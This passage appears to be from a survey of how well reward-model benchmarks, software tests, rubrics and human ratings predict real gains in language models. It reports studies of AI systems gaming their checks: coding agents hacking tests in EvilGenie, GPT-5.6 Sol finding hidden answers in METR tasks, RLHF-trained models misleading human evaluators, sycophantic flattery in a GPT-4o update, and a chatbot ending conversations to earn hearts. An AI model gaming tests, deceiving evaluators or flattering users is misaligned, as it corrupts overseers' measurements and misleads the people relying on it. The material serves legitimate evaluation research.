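Across several reward models, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.366 with the trained policies' average result on eight tests, while fidelity correlated at 0.947. The results were similar on RewardBench 2 (0.382 for accuracy and 0.924 for fidelity) and on PPE's human votes (0.220 and 0.963).

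The contrast is less decisive than it looks because nearly all of fidelity's advantage comes from one reward model, RRM-32B, which also prompted the idea. Without RRM-32B, the correlation for accuracy on HelpSteer3 rises to about 0.81 and the correlation for fidelity falls to about 0.90. The published numbers are consistent with a calculation over seven reward models, four of which Lai and colleagues trained themselves.

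Google's Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and graded whether the reasoning matched them, so fidelity partly measures agreement with Gemini. If Gemini is a better judge than these smaller models, fidelity would predict good results whether or not the written reasons determined the verdicts.

Still, the idea is promising, because a reward model that relies on a bad reason can judge every pair in a benchmark correctly and then fail once the policy learns to exploit that reason. Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to get both the verdict and the reasoning right. Compared with training for the verdict alone, this raised the final policy's average from 57.6 to 59.7 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, and from 59.4 to 61.7 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 barely changed for the smaller judge (72.9% and 73.1%), so it wouldn't have revealed the improvement.

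A benchmark may also measure agreement with people in general when the policy has to satisfy particular people. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good answers in which only one met a particular user's stated needs. Human raters gave the rejected answers at least 4.3 out of 5 for general quality but about 1.5 for meeting those needs. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most about 76% of the time.

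Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark predict the results of both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning better than earlier benchmarks of personal preference do. But they used the same kind of personal criteria to build the benchmark's pairs and to grade the final answers, so some of the agreement comes from that overlap. In the main test, the reward models weren't given the user's profile, so a high score there depends on predicting what most people with that question would want, which isn't quite the same as adapting to an individual.

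### Why the studies disagree

The main correlations between accuracy and the final result range from negative to 0.87:

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Users' votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Gold reward model | 0.75 |
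| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Reinforcement learning | Gold reward model | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Nine tests | 0.72, or 0.21 without one model |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests | 0.37 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning, one pass | Gold reward model | −0.28 |

The highest figures are for selection, and the lower ones are mostly for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of the original policy's outputs, which is very close to what an accuracy test measures. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores and on how the reward model scores the new outputs that the policy produces as training changes it. DPO, as Frick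 and colleagues used it, is closer to best-of-n sampling, since the reward model only had to pick the top answer from 16 by the original model. Their figure of 0.77 may therefore be too high for a team that uses reinforcement learning, and they warn that other training methods could give different results.

The range of reward models matters as well. If the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter, and a new group of reward models has $u$ times the original spread in accuracy, the correlation becomes

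$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and policy quality falls to 0.40 when the spread in the reward models' accuracies is a quarter as large. The reward models in *R-Align* all had accuracies between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so a low correlation is unsurprising even if accuracy matters a great deal over a wider range. A developer choosing among the top few entries on a benchmark is also comparing models within a narrow range of accuracy.

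The studies also measure success differently, so a reward model that is good by one study's standard may be mediocre by another's. Arena users vote for answers they like, so accuracy on other Arena votes predicts their votes better than accuracy on mathematics problems does. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness stayed the same. The standard tests that Malik and colleagues used mostly reward correct answers, and a gold reward model scores answers by what it learned from its own labels.

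Chance could account for much of what remains. On the transformed scale, the gap between 0.77 from nine reward models and 0.37 from seven is

$$1.02 - 0.38 = 0.64, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{4}} = 0.65$$

so the two results differ by only about one standard error, and could both have come from the same underlying correlation.

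## Does a reward based on tests or rubrics predict better?

A learned reward model can give the wrong score to outputs unlike those in its training comparisons. For some tasks, developers can avoid this problem with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the output. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs the code through a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for an output that passes every check and 0 for any other, so the average held-out reward is the share of new tasks that the policy passes.

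A fixed check gives no bonus for length or a confident tone, and it applies the same rule however far training has moved the policy. But somebody has to be able to write the rule down. A program can count the words in a summary, but no simple rule can measure whether the summary is clear.

Rubrics extend the idea to work that a program can't check. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a language model judges which of them an output meets. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $c_k$ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 otherwise, a common form of the reward is

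$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the post about the deposit might give five points for saying that the landlord kept it, three for saying that the poster has moved out, and two for adding nothing that isn't in the post. A summary that leaves out the move but meets the other criteria would get seven of the ten points, a reward of 0.7. People can read these criteria and argue about them, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters. But a language model still judges the summary, and its biases affect the reward.

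### Good work rejected, bad work accepted

A check can go wrong by rejecting good work or by accepting bad work. Suppose the old version of a model really solves 40 of 100 tasks and the new version solves 50:

| What the check does | Old version passes | New version passes | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Rejects a fifth of good work | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| Accepts a fifth of bad work | 52 | 60 | 8 |
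| Rejects a fifth of the old version's good work but a tenth of the new version's | 32 | 45 | 13 |
| Accepts a fifth of the old version's bad work but two fifths of the new version's | 52 | 70 | 18 |

If the check rejects a share $m$ of good work and accepts a share $f$ of bad work, and neither share changes between versions, then

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} \times (1 - m - f)$$

Constant error rates therefore make a gain look smaller than it is. The last two rows are more worrying because the new version is better at getting bad work past the check. In the last row, the measured gain would still be 12 if the new version solved no more tasks than the old one. Training encourages this because it reinforces any bad work that passes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

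### Two audits of SWE-bench

The tests in SWE-bench Verified produce both kinds of mistake. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug that developers fixed in an open-source project. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others should pass both before and after, to check that nothing else broke. The model's fix has to pass them all.

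OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the task description. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

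Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the full set, so a model working only from the descriptions could hardly score above 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Near that limit, a model can gain from prior exposure to the hidden requirements, as in the fourth row of the table. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 points. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a required setting from the project's release notes. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

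OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. This selection is good for finding tests that reject correct work, but it can't show how often the tests accept bad work.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the full set) to be broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. Many faults were of the kinds found in SWE-bench Verified, but some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the full set, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

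Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or by about 417 tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but even by the lower count of faults only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. But even if models had gone from failing to passing all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, at least 168 of the extra passes would have been on other tasks, so the faults can't explain the whole gain. Copying could explain some of the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories. A copied fix may be good code, but it doesn't show that the model could fix a new bug.

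### What held-out software tests miss

One defence against reward hacking is to hide some of the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well this works by giving coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The agents could see and change most of the tests, but the researchers hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. They also used language models as judges and checked for changes to the test files, then reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

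For nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors. Here are the results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the other 145, converted from the published percentages:

| Type of submission | Passed all tests | Failed only held-out tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 | 3 | 24 |
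| Clear reward hack | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Seventy submissions passed the visible tests, but nine were incorrect. The held-out tests caught six of the nine, including two genuine attempts that were too slow. The other three were shortcuts that passed because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. The held-out tests were a random sample from the same collection, so they had the same gap.

Gabor and colleagues found that language-model judges were better at detecting reward hacking. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the dataset had only 12 confirmed cases. The researchers also mostly reviewed submissions that an automatic method had already flagged, so they might not have noticed a hack that no method flagged. They note that other researchers had less success with such judges, particularly on larger collections of code.

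On the nine faulty problems, a third of the submissions from three companies' agents (nine of 27) were clear reward hacking, compared with about 1% (five of 435) on the sound problems. When tests reject correct answers, an agent that keeps working until it passes may have no honest way to succeed. Such tests can therefore also lead to more bad work being accepted, although nine problems are too few for a precise comparison.

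### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A program that passes good tests without exploiting flaws in them may still not be what a software project needs. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without showing it the tests. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. Reviewers then examined one submission for each of 15 tasks and found that none was ready for the project to use.

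Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers, who hadn't written the original code, roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical task. Problems with documentation and formatting were about as common among submissions that passed as among those that failed, so passing the tests was a poor predictor of these qualities.

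In a larger study the following March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would therefore score 50%.

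After this adjustment, the acceptance scores were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. The stated margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from 47 fixes and could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. At 55%, the gap would still be about 18 points.

The evidence about *gains* is weaker. Acceptance scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that held the record at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Acceptance scores would also rise more slowly if maintainers rejected the same share of passing fixes from every model. A higher test score would then still mean more usable code, but the improvement would be smaller than the gain in test score.

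Test scores alone can overstate or understate how much a new model has improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude 4 Opus passed on 60, but the share of fixes that maintainers accepted hardly changed because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then passed on only three more tasks than Claude 4 Opus, but most of its improvement was in code quality.

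To see whether the tests also rejected good work, maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed them. They found valid fixes for only one of the 27 tasks involved. OpenAI's audit may have found this problem more often because it selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. With only 27 tasks, the true rate could also be as high as 18%.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems, and newer models may do better.

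### When a rubric's judge has a known bias

With a rubric, researchers can rarely tell whether a rise in reward comes from better work or from the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the two visible by adding a bias of their own. They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on either general instructions or health questions. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, which gave a clean reward. Another looked for a single irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus:

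$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trained on the biased reward, and the researchers tracked both.

They tried four features with each set of questions. In six of the eight runs, the biased reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. They dated the split to the point where the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers and the average gap between the rewards had reached about 0.1, which means that a fifth of all answers had the feature. The table's last column gives the trained policy's score on a test of the same kind of task. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health.

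| Training questions | Feature that earned the bonus | Training step of the split | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Kind closing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
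| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Every policy that learned to exploit the bonus did worse than the one trained on the clean reward. But two of the health policies still did slightly better than the starting policy, so a policy can exploit a bias and still make some real progress.

The timing depended partly on how the feature related to good work. Wang and colleagues compared how often successful and unsuccessful answers had each feature in the first 60 steps. Features that were about as common in both groups generally took over early. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, so training at first worked against it, and the split came after more than 450 steps. Inspecting such a run at step 400 would have revealed little wrong. The feature was rare in the two runs with no split, which were kind phrases on instructions and a fixed format on health questions. The researchers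 suspect that longer training might have led the policy to find it.

Using another judge didn't always reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy that had learned to praise itself in the instruction-following task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores for habits the policy had picked up. An AI agent did better by searching the training records and comparing answers from different stages of training. Without access to the clean reward, it dated five of the six splits to within 16 steps and the sixth, which developed gradually, 82 steps late.

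The clean reward also came from a language model, so it could be biased too. The researchers compared it with human scores at 24 sampled evaluation steps and found a mean error of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean reward is therefore accurate enough to confirm a large fall in quality, but a change of a few hundredths could be judge error unless the error stays roughly constant during training. The experiment used one small policy and a very large bonus, so it shows how a judge's bias can dominate training, but not how often this happens with the weaker, overlapping biases of an ordinary judge.

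### One set of runs, three scores

Even if researchers detect every case of cheating, they still have to decide how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of different lengths. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It sometimes found hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task.

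| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the four tasks where it cheated gives three successes in six attempts, or 50%.

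None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't found an easier way. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

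The choice affects whether GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be an improvement. It could score below or far above an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

### Where the check nearly defines success

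Verifiable rewards are much more reliable when the check covers almost everything that people want. The sound problems in *EvilGenie* come close to this, because a programming contest asks only for a program that gives the right output quickly enough. The three companies' agents made 267 submissions that passed all the visible and held-out tests on these problems, and as far as the reviewers could tell, all but three were correct. Tests cover less of the job when the task is to fix a fault in a real project, and maintainers found only about half of the fixes that passed acceptable.

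Formal proof checking is the clearest case of a reliable test. A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a false proof can pass only if the checker has a fault. A correct proof always passes if it is written in the checker's language. The main risk is mistranslating the question, since a valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't help the user. For problems with exact answers, checking the answer is nearly as reliable if guessing is unlikely to succeed and the user needs only the answer. It gives less assurance to a user who needs the reasoning, because a policy can reach the right answer by a bad argument.

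In these cases, the error part of the gain ($\Delta e$) is close to zero, so almost all of the measured gain is real improvement on problems like the held-out ones. If a policy's pass rate on thousands of new problems rises from 40% to 50%, it solves about 10 more in every 100. This is stronger evidence than a gain of any size from a learned reward model with unknown biases. It doesn't prove that the policy learned anything from the reward, since even random rewards raised one model's scores. It also doesn't guarantee a gain on problems from elsewhere, as the small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues showed.

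## Do higher human ratings mean better results in use?

People ask language models for very little that can be checked as reliably as a formal proof, so developers usually treat human ratings as the final standard. A rating records what someone thinks of an output when they read it, not what happens when someone acts on it.

Labellers usually see one exchange out of context, have a few minutes at most, often can't check the facts, and bear none of the consequences. A labeller comparing two summaries of a customer complaint may well prefer the one that is clear and seems complete, even if it mentions a refund that nobody promised. A support worker who relied on that summary might pay the refund, and the labeller would never hear about the company's loss. Users have a better idea of what they wanted, but they too usually rate an answer before they find out whether it worked.

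A team could measure any of three outcomes:

| Outcome | What it means for the complaint summariser | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate preference | Workers like the new summaries more | Ratings, votes between two outputs, thumbs-up clicks |
| Task success | Workers handle more complaints correctly | Experts check the decisions workers made with each version |
| Long-term benefit | Customers have fewer repeat problems, and workers keep their skills | Follow both groups for months |

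One of these can improve while another gets worse. Workers may like summaries that lead them to wrong decisions. Or they may decide well this month but stop reading the complaints themselves, and so miss more of the summariser's errors later.

Results usually take much more data to measure than ratings do. If workers mishandle 2% of complaints with the old version and 2.5% with the new one, detecting the difference with 80% power takes

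$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.025 \times 0.975)}{0.005^2} \approx 13{,}800$$

complaints for each version, compared with the 196 posts that were enough for the gain in reward.

The standard way to compare two versions in use is an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. But random assignment doesn't change what the team measures, so an A/B test that counts thumbs-up clicks still measures immediate preference.

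### Approval without correctness

Human approval can rise even when no more of a model's answers are correct, because people accept more wrong answers when those answers become more convincing. Similarly, the pass rate on a faulty software test can rise without more of the code being correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this effect on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained a model for each task by reinforcement learning, then had people judge outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without telling them which model wrote each one.

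The 35 people who judged the arguments could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the question task. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

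| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

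Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in accepted errors doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

The evaluators were careful. They used the full three minutes on each question in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before training. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves, and the programs often passed all of those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less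 often.

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training would have had the same effect. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages drastically during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. Under these conditions, a policy can learn only to make its answers sound right.

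Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again shortened the passages for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to learn, and the older model or its prompting may explain the rest. They found a milder form of the problem in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they didn't retrain that model.

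Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many developers with limited computing power shorten texts this way. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The critique mainly concerns why the model learned to mislead. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and its evaluators did have the full passage. So the original results still show that approval can rise by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in correctness, even when evaluators are paid to be right. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs to judge an answer.

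*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, is the best-documented case of user feedback making a deployed model worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive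 actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

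A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.4 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 0.5 points lower on the signal from users' clicks. The frank answer has the higher total score until the click signal's weight passes 0.8 times that of the main signal, after which training favours the flattering answer.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward signal also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the A/B test partly measured what the training had optimised. It could confirm that users liked the answers but was poorly suited to showing whether they liked them because of flattery.

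Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no evaluation for it in its release process. It gave the positive numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

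OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It committed to blocking a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some updates and comment on them before release.

OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, so we can't tell how much users preferred the new version or whether the clicks alone would have caused the problem. But the case does show that a company can withdraw a model within days of release even after it scored well offline and real users approved of it.

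### Predicting hearts

Offline scores can predict users' reactions very well. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot, which about one reply in a thousand receives. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict hearts, then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests. With ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99.

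None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues next trained two versions on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, with a small or a larger weight on the hearts. They compared both with a version trained without that reward, on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
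|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The offline score predicted the direction correctly even after the policy had trained on it. The 28% rise means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The result for the smaller weight is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person can send many. If the standard error were 10% larger, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

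The lower helpfulness scores came from another reward model. Such scores have no fixed zero, so the size of the 16% fall has no clear meaning, but its direction is worrying. The replies also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the larger weight learned to end conversations that weren't over, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish.

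Higher reward scores therefore did predict higher ratings, but the evidence that higher ratings mean greater benefit looks weak. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them more often were also more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people who like the chatbot will give more hearts and stay longer, so this doesn't show that training a model to earn hearts makes anyone stay. The researchers also warn that long-term signals such as staying are much harder to predict from individual replies. Their reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

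### Predicting whether people come back

Meta has since tested a different offline score against many more live experiments. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a person would start a new session within six hours. They had each candidate version of an assistant respond to the same 4,832 conversation excerpts, averaged the classifier's scores, and subtracted the average for the version in use. They then converted this difference into a predicted change in engagement, using three further facts about the candidate and the test, including whether the candidate belonged to a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability.

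The full dataset has 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. The best evidence comes from the 113 comparisons in the last eight experiments, which ran after the researchers had finalized the method. In the table, a prediction is right if the A/B test found a significant change in the same direction over seven days. The raw score uses only the classifier, while the adjusted score also includes the second step.

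| Comparisons | Score | Changes predicted | Right | Wrong direction | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier (78) | Raw | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
| Same tier (78) | Adjusted | 42 | 25 | 0 | 17 |
| Different tiers (35) | Raw | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| Different tiers (35) | Adjusted | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The raw score nearly always got the direction of the change wrong when the two models differed in capability. Adjusting the score fixed this, and the researchers traced the fix to the model's tier label. Overall, the adjusted score detected 58 of the 68 significant changes and never got the direction wrong.

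The same-tier rows matter most for a team comparing two checkpoints of one model. In those rows, the raw score did almost as well as the adjusted score, and there isn't enough evidence to conclude that the adjustment helped. Both scores missed about a quarter or more of the 33 real changes, and about 40% of the changes they predicted didn't show up clearly in the A/B test. Some of those may have been real but too small for the test to detect.

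Li and colleagues also tested five other offline evaluators that teams at the company were using, a mixture of model judges and rule-based checks, and all five did worse than the adjusted score. The test used 157 comparisons and combined the share of predictions that were right with the share of real changes found into one figure, which is 100% for a perfect predictor. The adjusted score reached 72%, the best of the other five reached 47%, and the worst got nothing right. Li and colleagues designed their own score to predict engagement, and the others may have had different purposes, but a team that used those other scores to forecast user behaviour would often have been wrong.

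The study has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. They computed every prediction before the relevant experiment, but decided how to analyse the results afterwards. Comparisons within an experiment often share a control group, so the 113 comparisons provide less evidence than 113 separate experiments would. The study also measures only engagement, and a person may come back within six hours because the first answer was useful, or because it was wrong and they have to ask again.

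### When users change with the model

An offline test gives both models the same prompts, but in an A/B test each group of users writes its own, and people may ask for different things once they learn what a model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that the two tests can therefore rank models differently.

Suppose the old version succeeds on 90% of routine writing tasks and 40% of difficult ones, and the new version on 92% and 50%. In an offline test with 80% routine tasks, the old version scores

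$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 80\%$$

and the new one 83.6%. But if users of the new version gain confidence and bring it as many difficult tasks as routine ones, its success rate in the A/B test is

$$0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 71\%$$

The success rate falls nine points in the live test, even though the new version is better at both kinds of task, only because people try harder tasks. The offline ranking is therefore more useful in this example. An A/B test that counted how many tasks people completed in a week might have shown the improvement. *When Both Sides Adapt* gives a condition under which the offline and live rankings must agree, and recommends a live experiment when a developer can't be confident that it holds.

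The model can also behave differently with different users. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) presents evidence that a model can answer the same question differently in a standard offline test and in a logged-in user's session, where products such as ChatGPT draw on stored memories of the user. Memory may have mattered for the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI found that it made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

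### Medical advice that gets lost

Health questions are a good test of whether accurate answers help people, because the person asking has to decide what to do next. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to decide whether to see a professional.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked. Each participant read medical scenarios from a set of ten, and had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose the right level of care.

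| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models on their own | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

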